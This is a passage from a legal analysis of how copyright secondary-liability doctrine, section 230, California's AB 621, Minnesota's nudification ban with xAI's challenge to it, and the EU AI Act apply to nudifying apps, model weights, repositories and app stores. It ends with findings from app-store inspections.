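Some apps do nothing but turn photographs of clothed women into nudes. If the operator of such an app has advertised it for use on classmates or colleagues, the advertisements are evidence of inducement, much like Grokster's marketing. The argument that the app is tailored to unlawful use is less secure, because a product need only be capable of substantial lawful use to defeat it. The operator would point to adults who alter pictures of themselves or of consenting partners. In the Betamax case, a lower court had found that infringement was the recorder's major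 or most conspicuous use, and its maker still won. A judge may dismiss the consent argument as a pretext, but an app with bland advertising and a box for users to confirm consent would be a harder case than one that promises to undress strangers.

A general-purpose image model is much closer to the Betamax. People use it for illustration, design and many other lawful purposes, and its publisher normally doesn't promote it for fake nudes. The publisher surely knows that some people will make them, but under *Cox* that knowledge isn't enough for liability. Leaving out a safety filter wouldn't be enough by itself either. In *Grokster*, the lack of filters counted because there was other evidence of intent, including a business that earned more as use increased.

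A notice therefore makes little legal difference in either case, because it gives the recipient knowledge, and under the *Cox* test knowledge doesn't decide the outcome. The app's operator is exposed to liability before anyone complains, because its advertising proves what it intended. The model's publisher doesn't become liable by receiving complaints, however many there are.

Adapters fall in between. An adapter made to produce sexual images of a named actress has hardly any innocent use, but one that reproduces her face in any setting has several, including satire and authorised film work. An adapter's description and sample images would probably be enough to tell which kind it is.

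The store or repository that lists the tool is a step further from the harm. The Supreme Court looked at Cox's internet service as a whole, and an app store as a whole clearly has lawful uses. Under that approach, the operator of a nudifying app could be liable while the store was not, unless the store had promoted the app. Section 1201, the basis of the order upheld in *Corley*, bans tools based on their purpose and marketing, but only tools that break digital locks.

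European law gives notices more force, because under the Digital Services Act a host that ignores a sufficiently clear one can lose its protection.

### Whether the weights contain copies

*Cox* limits liability for other people's infringement. It doesn't protect someone who makes or distributes copies, and direct infringement does not require intent. A copyright owner could therefore avoid the *Cox* test by arguing that a model's weights are a copy of the owner's work. Every upload and download of the weights would then copy the work, and the owner could name the weights file as the infringing item in a section 512 notice.

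The argument depends on memorisation, which happens when training imprints a particular text or picture so strongly that someone can get it back out of the model. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that memorised material is in the model itself and counts as a "reproduction" under copyright law. They contrast models with video recorders, which contain none of the films they copy. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that a model counts as a copy of a work if it can generate that work. They add that the law doesn't require a copy to be readable by people, since no digital file is.

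Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, draw a narrower legal conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They expect US courts to find a copy only where getting the work out is straightforward, which has to be tested work by work and model by model. Three findings from experiments on books show the range:

- Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B has largely memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from almost anywhere in it, the model has a better than 95% chance of producing the next 50 exactly.
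- Some other passages come out only about once in a thousand tries.
- For the novel *Sandman Slim*, thousands of attempts produced nothing significant.

Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy of *Harry Potter* in that model and no copy of *Sandman Slim*. Passages between these two extremes are harder to classify. A model that produces a passage once in a thousand tries has clearly learned it, since the chance of generating unseen text of that length was at most about one in ten thousand trillion. But the other 999 answers are not stored ready-made in the weights, and Lemley and Cooper compare what is stored to a set of ingredients. They doubt that this is a "copy" if extraction really takes that many tries, although some methods of running a model will return such a passage on the first try if every alternative is even less likely.

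Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in copyright suits. A narrow definition of "copy" would suit these former clients, though the finding about *Harry Potter* would not. The US Copyright Office takes the broader view that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy. No US court has decided the point, but several have rejected the simpler claim that a model infringes merely because its developer trained it on protected works.

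Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025.

| | GEMA v. OpenAI | Getty Images v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Munich Regional Court I, 11 November 2025 | High Court, London, 4 November 2025 |
| Who sued | German society that licenses music rights | Photograph and film library |
| Model | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion |
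| Finding on the weights | Contain the disputed lyrics | Store none of the images |
| Result on that point | Infringing reproduction | Not an "infringing copy" |
| Appeal | OpenAI appealed; pending in Munich | Getty appealed; hearing due in November 2026 |

The Munich dispute was over the lyrics of nine songs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the court was convinced someone could reproduce the lyrics from the models. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, MME (2026) reports.

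Getty dropped its main copyright claim at the end of the proceedings, which left the London judge to decide the narrower question of whether Stable Diffusion was an infringing article that Stability AI had supplied in the UK. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, notes that the judge accepted that an "article" need not be a physical object, which matters for anything people download. But according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), she found that exposure to Getty's pictures had changed the weights, but that the weights had never stored the pictures' visual information.

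The rulings conflict less than they appear to. One concerned lyrics that a language model was shown to have produced. The other concerned an image model, and was decided on different evidence under another country's law. Lemley and Cooper's case-by-case approach could accommodate both. Lee and colleagues cite research that extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion, so the London ruling does not establish that the model has memorised nothing.

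Higher courts may change either result. The London judge gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* anticipated a Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. The Munich court chose not to refer its case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has a related Hungarian dispute before it, *Like Company v. Google*. The Advocate General, who advises that court, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. The finding reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* concerns chatbots that fetch news articles in real time, not what a model's weights contain.

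Even if courts accept that weights can be copies, the argument helps copyright owners rather than people depicted in nudified images. A publisher or photographer whose work a model had memorised could demand that a repository remove the model, whether or not anyone used it for nudifying. Lemley and Cooper point out that open-weight models would be more exposed than closed ones because publishing the weights multiplies the copies, a result they find hard to defend as policy. The developer could also argue that the copying was fair use or too trivial to count.

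The argument looks most promising against an adapter that depicts one person. Training an adapter on twenty photographs involves repeating each one many times, which makes memorisation more likely. The photographer might then have a reasonable claim that the adapter contains the photographs. The person depicted would have the same claim only if the photographs were selfies, and would first have to find out which ones the uploader used.

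### A notice names one item, and a model has endless outputs

A host can comply with a copyright notice by deleting the item named in it. Someone who complains about an AI model usually objects to an output, such as a fake nude on a forum. They can identify that picture and its address in a notice, but they can't list the pictures the model might produce next. Lemley and Cooper estimate that a model's possible outputs outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

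The weights of a nudifying model often contain nothing about the victim to remove. The user supplies the photograph when running the tool, and the model fills in the body from what it has learned about bodies in general. A model retrained without any pictures of the victim could still generate a fake nude image of her.

Where the complaint does concern something the model has memorised, the obvious remedy is to remove only that item, but Lemley and Cooper say this is very difficult, perhaps impossible, and could damage the model's unrelated abilities. Training a new model without the work is possible, but no developer could afford to do it for each complaint. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted the difficulty of removal but still put the burden on the provider, and it suggests filtering outputs and changing future versions.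 A company that runs its own model can quickly add a filter, but not to copies people have already downloaded, and a repository that only stores the file has no access to the outputs.

A repository that receives such a notice can therefore either delete the whole model, which also removes it for lawful users, or leave it up. It will also struggle to check the claim. Suppose the notice alleges that a model has memorised a passage, and the passage appears on average once in 1,000 random attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so a reviewer who made 1,000 attempts would miss it 37% of the time, and would need about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. These figures are for a single passage and assume the reviewer has a suitable prompt.

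A duty to find identical copies, like the one in the Take It Down Act, would also find few copies of a model. Users routinely convert models to smaller formats or merge them with others, and each change produces a file with a different digital fingerprint.

Notice and takedown suits a single-purpose adapter much better than a general-purpose model, because a host can usually judge the adapter from its page, and deleting it doesn't affect people who use the larger model for something else. In the United States, though, the complainant still needs a law that makes the host legally responsible for the file.

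### Section 230 and the hosts of tools

The main obstacle to such a law is section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the DMCA safe harbour, this immunity doesn't depend on removing anything. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that it continues even after a host learns about a defamatory post. The court reasoned that liability based on notices would push hosts to delete whatever anyone complained about. Critics now make roughly the same objection to the Take It Down Act.

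Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, or, since a 2018 amendment, certain sex-trafficking claims. Because of the intellectual property exception, copyright needed its own safe harbour, which is why the best-known American takedown procedure covers copyrighted works such as films and songs.

That exception might also help some people whose faces appear in fakes. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers this right. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, limited the exception to federal intellectual property law in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007). The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, allowed a newsreader's claim under that state's law in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). An actress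 whose name and face are used to advertise an adapter would therefore have a better chance of suing the repository in Philadelphia than in San Francisco. A student who appears in a private fake that nobody has used commercially would probably have no such claim in either city.

Section 230 immunity covers only information that another person provided, so a service loses it for material it helps to create. The operator of a nudifying website runs the model that makes the picture, and would find it hard to argue that the visitor alone provided it. A repository that generates images from uploaded adapters has a similar problem with those images, even if the immunity covers its download pages.

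It is an open question whether section 230 protects a store that merely lists a nudifying app. In *Ginsberg v. Google* (2022), a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Google should have removed the messaging app Telegram from its store over extremist content, because choosing which apps to carry is a publisher's decision. Later that year, in litigation over casino-style games, another federal judge in California ruled that Apple, Google and Facebook were immune for hosting the games but not for processing players' payments for virtual chips. Together, the rulings suggest that section 230 is more likely to protect a store that lists a free nudifying app than one that takes a commission on the app's subscriptions.

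Repositories can also argue that a file of weights is literally information. A plaintiff might respond that the harm comes from what the weights do, citing *Corley*, where the court distinguished what code expresses from what it does. That distinction arose under the First Amendment, not section 230, so a court could easily decline to apply it.

Congress can settle these questions for federal law by writing a duty that overrides section 230 immunity. States have less room because section 230 displaces conflicting state laws. They have still begun to legislate about nudifying tools, and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has sued Minnesota.

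## Laws aimed at nudifying tools, and the duties they put on hosts and stores

California, Minnesota and the European Union have passed laws on nudifying tools, which copyright law and the Take It Down Act barely cover. California kept the notice requirement and strengthened its effect. A company that provides services to a nudifying site is presumed to be knowingly helping it if the company ignores a victim's evidence for 30 days. Minnesota requires no notice and makes whoever runs the tool liable from the first fake. The EU banned a class of AI systems, so anyone reporting a nudifying app to a store can cite a specific law.

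| | California AB 621 | Minnesota HF 1606 | EU AI Act ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 August 2026; on hold since 2 October | 2 December 2026 |
| Target | Services whose main purpose is sexual fakes, and their suppliers | Any site, app or program that lets a user nudify a real person | AI systems meant for such fakes, or foreseeably producing them without adequate safeguards |
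| What starts the duty | For suppliers, evidence from a victim or prosecutor | Nothing; it applies from the start | Nothing for the ban itself; a report, for hosts under the DSA |
| App stores | Probably covered, subject to section 230 | Mainly through a ban on promotion | Through DSA notices |
| Bare weights | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Top penalty | $50,000 per violation in prosecutors' cases; $250,000 in statutory damages to a victim | $500,000 for each access, download or use | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

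### California: 30 days to stop serving a nudifying site

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) strengthens a 2019 law that let people sue anyone who made and shared a sexual deepfake of them. David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney, sponsored the bill after suing the operators of several large nudifying websites in August 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), Chiu told legislators that existing law did not reach the companies that keep such sites running.

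AB 621 defines a "deepfake pornography service" as a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create digitally made or altered sexual material. Anyone who runs one counts as both creating and disclosing the fakes. A court will presume that the operator knew the person depicted had not consented unless the operator produces that person's written consent. A statement on the site forbidding non-consensual fakes is no defence, so a box where users confirm they have permission gives the operator little protection.

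The rule for suppliers is the part that resembles notice and takedown. It covers anyone who provides a service that enables the "ongoing operation" of such a site. The supplier's time limit starts when a depicted person or a public prosecutor sends it sufficient evidence. The message must name the nudifying service, describe in general terms what the supplier does for it, and include the sender's contact details. If the supplier prominently displays a customer service email or reporting form on its website, the sender must use it.

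Suppose a student in Sacramento finds a fake nude of herself, and a classmate admits making it on a particular website. She identifies the site's hosting company and its card payment processor. On 1 March she writes to both, names the site, explains what each company does for it, and attaches screenshots of the site's advertising. The hosting company ends the contract on 20 March, so the presumption never applies to it. The payment processor does nothing, and its 30 days run out on 31 March.

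If the student sues in April, the court will presume that the payment company knowingly facilitated the abuse or recklessly aided it. The company can probably try to rebut this, since the statute doesn't make the presumption conclusive. If the company loses, she can recover either her actual losses or statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000, rising to $250,000 if it acted with malice. She can also claim its profits from the fakes, punitive damages and legal fees. A prosecutor could bring a separate case for $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone was harmed.

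A copyright owner gets much less from a notice, because the owner must still prove the host liable, which *Cox* has made harder. AB 621 itself creates liability for suppliers. If a supplier receives good evidence and doesn't stop within 30 days, the statute presumes facilitation, so the supplier can't argue that knowledge alone is not enough.

The California procedure also has fewer safeguards than the DMCA. The sender doesn't swear to anything, the bill sets no penalty for false evidence, and a site that loses its server or payment service can't file a counter-notice. The 30 days give the supplier time to check, but a payment company has little reason to defend a small customer accused of selling fake nudes. A lawful adult site that makes images of invented people could lose its payment service this way. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, won amendments that limited the rule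 to ongoing services and clarified what counts as sufficient notice, but it still opposed the 30-day mechanism.

Only a depicted person or a public prosecutor can send the notice that starts the deadline, so a charity or researcher who finds twenty nudifying sites has to persuade a prosecutor to send one. Victims often don't know which tool made their picture or who supplies it, so prosecutors are the more promising complainants. They can send evidence about many sites and follow a site to its next host. Moore and Clayton found that this kind of persistence matters most in getting material removed.

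An app store fits the description of a supplier because it distributes the app and its updates and often collects the payments. But AB 621 exempts conduct that federal law protects, including under section 230, so a store has a better defence for listing an app than for charging its subscribers. Internet providers are not liable just for carrying traffic. Cutting off payments may be the most effective measure, because a nudifying site can rent another server in a day but needs some way to charge customers.

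The bill is a poor fit for model repositories. Making sexual fakes is not the primary purpose of a general-purpose image model, and a file of weights is hard to describe as a "service". A repository might count as a supplier if a nudifying site fetched a model from it every time the site's server restarted, but if the operator downloaded the file months ago, the repository is no longer enabling the site's ongoing operation.

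### Minnesota: liability without a notice

Most deepfake laws penalise the people who use the tools, not those who make them (Fortune, 2026). MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that Texas and California have laws aimed at operators of nudifying services, while Florida and Utah require platforms to remove intimate images on request. Minnesota went further than any of them. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify images, and from nudifying images for them. It also bans advertising or promoting such tools.

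Under the law, to "nudify" means to alter or generate an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part not visible in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it is that person's body. The law has no exception for consent, so it applies even when a woman wants a fake nude of herself. It does exempt tools that require the user's "technical skill", meaning a substantial application of human skill and judgment in shaping the output, so the ban does not cover painting over a photograph by hand in an editing program.

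The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages. Twenty fakes could cost an operator $10 million in penalties. The operator can be liable without having known about the fakes, received a complaint or been given a deadline to act.

Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, told a House committee that nudifying apps were available in nearly every app store, but the law doesn't mention stores. A store controls its catalogue, while the user nudifies a picture with the app itself, so the ban on promotion is a firmer basis for a case against a store, particularly one that sells advertisements for these apps or features them in search results. The law also expressly leaves section 230 untouched, which gives the store another defence.

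Minnesota's law might reach weights more easily than California's, because it covers "software" and downloads and applies regardless of the tool's primary purpose. The expertise needed to run weights may not exempt their publisher, because the exemption concerns skill in controlling the output, and a person who has installed a model may need only one sentence to produce a fake. The publisher's better argument is that weights can't nudify anything without other software. A repository that also generates images for its visitors can't make that argument, because its own service makes the picture. Minnesota's law applies only to claims that arise on or after 1 August 2026, so it offers no remedy for fakes that people made earlier.

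### xAI's lawsuit

xAI offers an image generator called Grok Imagine, which lets users edit photographs by typing instructions. It sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and asked the federal court to block the law as a violation of the First Amendment.

xAI's main complaint is that the law restricts speech because of what a picture shows and covers far too many pictures. Minnesota law defines an "intimate part" to include the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. xAI argues that the ban could therefore cover shirtless men, people in swimwear and political satire, and gave the example of an AI image of two American politicians as sumo wrestlers. Lawyers call this an overbreadth argument. A court can strike down a law for overbreadth if a substantial number of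 its applications are unconstitutional relative to its proper uses.

xAI also objects to liability without fault. Its own rules forbid users to undress real people, and under the Minnesota law it could owe $500,000 when someone gets around its filters. It argued that less restrictive laws already deal with the harm, including the Take It Down Act.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that the images are the users' speech, not xAI's, and that xAI can't defend the speech of users whose conduct it bans and has even sued over. It also argued that the law regulates a tool, not a message, relying partly on *Corley* (the DeCSS case) and a 2024 appeal ruling that section 1201 regulates conduct. The judges in the 2024 case compared selling a circumvention tool to selling lock picks for breaking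 into bookstores.

One weakness of the copyright comparison is that Minnesota's law applies to a program based on what the resulting picture shows. DeCSS unlocked a disc whatever film was on it, so a court could ban what the program did without looking at any film. The state's lawyers replied that nudity alone expresses nothing and that the law is not aimed at any idea, citing Supreme Court decisions about nude dancing. If the court accepts this, the law has to pass only the more lenient of two tests, the one used in *Corley*. Otherwise, Minnesota must show that no less restrictive law would work as well.

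The state's answer on satire is hard to follow. Its lawyers wrote that the ban "fully exempts parody and satire" because a reasonable person wouldn't believe such a picture. But a paragraph earlier they said that turning a politician into a shirtless strongman is acceptable as long as nobody uses an automatic tool to do it. If satire were fully exempt, the choice of tool wouldn't matter. On consensual images, they argued that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one.

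The lawyers' strongest argument is that takedown laws act too late, because the harm begins when the tool makes the picture. Somebody has to see the picture and find a platform with a removal process before it can be taken down, and the authorities have to identify the maker before they can prosecute. Evidence before the legislature indicated that more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. The lawyers compared laws about dissemination to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. They also quoted *Grokster*, where the Supreme Court observed that when many people infringe with a shared product, pursuing its distributor may be the only practical course.

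xAI's own figures helped the state. By its account, it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026. The company presents this as diligent enforcement. The attorney general's lawyers treated numbers of that size as proof that the existing laws were not enough.

On 18 August, the US Justice Department filed a statement that supported xAI's case but took no position on the injunction (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law, which relies on removal after a request, and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. Gizmodo quotes its warning that states "must be careful not to impose excessive measures". The federal government was in effect arguing that the duty should go no further than notice and takedown,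 which Minnesota considered inadequate.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue, and that the balance of harms favoured the state. He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later, since the state had already asked him to dismiss the case. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) correctly presents the ruling as a victory for the state, but the ruling did not decide the free speech question.

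*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI told the court it had disabled nudification for users in the state, and that its filters were intervening in over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesota. The law changed Grok without any victim having to find an image or contact anyone first. The 10% figure comes from xAI, which wanted to show that the law was burdensome, and it doesn't separate blocked nudification requests from blocked harmless edits.

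xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while the appeal continues. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI had disputed the finding of delay. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts don't usually grant such an order unless they think the appeal has a fair chance, but it is impossible to tell whether the judges were worried about free speech, the absence of fault or the size of the penalties. No later ruling appears to have followed by early December.

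Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to clarify what an AI company must have known or intended before a state can punish it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected. A takedown notice supplies that knowledge. If the Eighth Circuit objects to Minnesota's law because it imposes liability without fault, the state could fix it by adding a notice step like California's, but enforcement would then depend again on victims finding the tool.

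### The EU ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the practices that the Union bans outright. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two, one on non-consensual intimate material and one on child sexual abuse material. The first, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids anyone to supply or use an AI system that makes or alters realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

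Read literally, the ban could cover any capable image model, but the regulation's preamble narrows it. A provider, meaning a company or person that supplies a system, breaks the ban only if it intends the system for such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers, who use a system under their own authority, break the ban only if they use it to make such material.

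The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and providing "notice and action mechanisms", the EU's term for notice and takedown. Safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report. A complaint can therefore matter to the maker of a general-purpose model in a way it does not under *Cox*. If users keep reporting that a chatbot makes fake nudes of real people and its provider doesn't fix the problem, the reports are evidence that its safeguards are inadequate. A system without adequate safeguards is unlawful.

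The three laws treat consent differently. The EU allows an app made for sexual images of real people if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. California accepts only a signed written agreement, and Minnesota makes no exception for consent. *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that supported the EU ban, had asked for mandatory consent checks like the EU's.

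### How a ban makes a report to a store effective

AlgorithmWatch argued for the ban partly because the Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly deals with how fakes spread on platforms. Euronews (2026) also describes the earlier European approach as treating nudification as a matter of content, privacy and transparency. The DSA leaves other laws to define what is illegal, so before December 2026, someone who reported a nudifying app to a store had to find a law that the app itself broke, rather than one broken by its users' pictures.

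The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that relates to an illegal product or activity, so it covers a store listing for a banned AI system. Suppose a researcher in Dublin finds an app advertised in a store as able to undress any woman from a photograph. She sends the store the page's address, explains that Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits supplying such a system, and adds her name and a statement of good faith. A diligent reviewer can see from the page that the app is unlawful without detailed legal analysis. The store therefore now knows about the illegal listing, and it loses its protection from liability if it doesn't act promptly.

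The researcher's notice is stronger than one under American copyright law, but a store that loses its protection has not necessarily broken the ban. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time, which the provider normally does. Any liability for a store that carries the app afterwards would have to come from national law or the AI Act's separate duties for distributors.

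A notice about a general-purpose image app has much less effect. The app's legality depends on whether the provider's safeguards are reasonable and match the state of the art, which a store employee can't determine from a listing. The DSA doesn't require stores to carry out such a detailed examination in response to a notice. Reports to stores will therefore work best against apps that advertise their purpose, and an operator can make those reports less effective by changing the app's description.

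National authorities can act without first receiving a notice. Euronews reports that they can pull unsafe AI products from the EU market, and the fines for breaking the ban are among the largest in the Act. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the enforcement of Article 5 as highly fragmented and decentralised, so regulators may act against an app in one country but not in another.

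### Weights, adapters and the open-source exemption

A weights file alone probably falls outside the EU ban, because Article 5 applies to AI systems. The AI Act defines a system as something that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as images or text, and its original preamble adds that a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that reading, a repository that stores only a model or an adapter does not host a banned system, so a DSA notice that cites Article 5 would fail.

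The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but expressly not those that fall under the ban in Article 5. An open-source licence therefore wouldn't exempt a free undressing program that combines open weights with an interface. It may matter more whether the developer acted commercially. The Act covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not users pay, and hobbyists who post a program for free could argue that their activity wasn't commercial.

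A company that releases a complete image generator with open weights is in a harder position. Under the preamble, it should anticipate misuse, including ways of getting round the safeguards "without significant technical modification". Switching off a filter by changing one setting is surely not a significant modification. It is less clear whether loading an adapter is, because it changes what the model can do but takes a beginner only a few minutes. The preamble also requires corrective measures to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. In practice that may mean publishing a safer version and withdrawing the old one.

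The European Commission may settle some of this in its guidelines for the ban. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Repositories would benefit most from knowing whether a model page with sample images and a ready-made configuration for running the model counts as supplying a system.

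A repository can already receive a valid DSA notice about an adapter page on other grounds. The page's sample images may be illegal fakes of a real person under national criminal law, and a victim can report them. The host could satisfy such a notice by deleting the images and leaving the adapter file up.

The ban on use has a gap for individuals, because the AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A student who runs a downloaded model at home may qualify for this exemption. The new regulation leaves such cases to criminal law and doesn't rule out prosecution.

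### Britain and Australia

The British government announced in December 2025 that it would make it a crime to create or supply a nudifying tool, and in January 2026 said it would put the offence in the Crime and Policing Bill. Parliament had already made it a crime to create or request an intimate fake of an adult without consent. The proposed offence covers tools designed for nudifying, so it would exclude general-purpose models and most of what a model repository holds. Prosecution would not depend on anyone first sending the supplier a notice, but the police would have to find a supplier within reach of a British court.

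Australia comes closer to regulating repositories by name. Under the Online Safety Act, the national online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces industry codes and standards with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. One of these standards, in force since December 2024, has a category for "model distribution platforms", sites where people upload AI models for others to use. These platforms must have terms that prohibit unlawful use and must act on breaches they learn of, whether or not a file of weights counts as an AI system. But the standard deals with the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content, so it does more for children whose photographs are nudified than for adults.

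## Inspections and enforcement records: what happened to nudifying apps

Most of the laws aimed at nudifying tools are less than a year old, and an appeals court has suspended Minnesota's. Apple and Google have a longer enforcement record. They have removed nudifying apps from their stores under their own rules, usually after an outsider identified the apps. This works much like notice and takedown, except that no statute requires it. Regulators have pursued nudifying websites, most actively in Australia.

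### The January and April inspections

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results and dozens more apps from a list that CNBC had shared. The testers used pictures of AI-generated women. With image and video generators, they uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. With face-swap apps, they tried to put her face on a picture of a naked woman. They used only free features. If an app had none, they looked for templates on its home screen that showed women undressed.

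The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* reports 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could show a woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini. Both stores carried 38 of these, so there were 64 distinct apps. The group later described the result as more than 100 apps, which counts those 38 twice.

Google's rules already banned apps that "claim to undress people". Apple's rules barred "overtly sexual or pornographic material" but did not mention nudifying. Both companies asked for the list of apps. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of them and warned the developers of others, while the project counted 27. Google first said it had suspended several, and hours later it had removed 31. Each store removed a little over half of the apps on its list.

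Some of the others stayed because their developers changed them. A Polish company told the project that it had released an Android version with stronger filters that same day and needed more time for the iPhone version. The DMCA has no equivalent, since an infringing copy of a film can only be removed. Fixing an app that many people use for harmless edits is probably better than removing it, provided somebody tests it again later.

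Google removed apps about as quickly as X responded to copyright notices in the 2024 audit. But the complainants were a campaign group and a broadcaster about to publish a story. No one appears to have published a test of how quickly a store responds when nudifying apps are reported through its ordinary complaint form, so it is unclear whether a victim or a teacher would get the same result.

In April the Tech Transparency Project examined whether the stores' own search systems lead people to such apps. It set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, searched for seven terms in each store, and tested the first ten results for each term, including advertisements. *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* reports that 18 of the 46 distinct apps (39%) found through Apple's searches could undress women, as could 20 of the 49 (41%) found through Google's.

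In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for a nudifying app. Two of the Google searches returned a strip of sponsored apps. One of those apps had a template for removing the clothes from an uploaded photo of a real person. The stores also suggested search terms as the testers typed, and these led to nine nudifying apps on Apple's store and two on Google's.

A store that sells an advertisement for an app helps promote the app as well as listing it. Minnesota's ban on promoting nudifying tools would apply most directly to these sales, if the appeal court lets the law take effect again. Apple removed 15 apps after the project and Bloomberg News sent it their findings. Google removed seven and said its review was continuing.

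### How many of the April apps were new

The project's two inspections don't show that the number of nudifying apps fell, because they used different methods. In January the project tested as many suspect apps as it could find and identified 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store. In April it tested only the first ten results for each search term and identified 20 on Google Play and 18 on the App Store.

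The published figures also don't show how many of the April apps were new, how many the testers had missed in January, and how many had come back after removal. The project names four apps on Google Play that it had also found in January. In April, three of them no longer produced nudes but would still put a woman in a bikini. The fourth had no free features to test, and its lawyer said that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found that it complied with the rules. None of the four is a clear case of an app that Google removed and then let back in.

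Most of the other April apps were therefore either new or missed by the January testers, and the earnings suggest they were missed. The April apps had earned $122 million over their lifetimes, slightly more than the $117 million for January's longer list. An app launched since January could hardly have earned much of that in under three months, so the biggest earners were probably already in the stores in January, whether or not the testers found them. Confirming this would require a list of app identifiers with the dates on which each store added and removed them, and neither store publishes one for these apps.

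### What the download totals count

The totals attached to these inspections are large and easy to misread. They come from AppMagic, a company that estimates app downloads and revenue.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Terms such as "nudify", plus CNBC's list | 7 terms, first 10 results | 14 terms, first 15 results, on accounts for a 13-year-old |
| Apps counted | 64 distinct (55 Google, 47 Apple) | 20 Google, 18 Apple | 135 across both stores |
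| Removed afterwards | 31 by Google, 27 or 28 by Apple | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple | Some by each store |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

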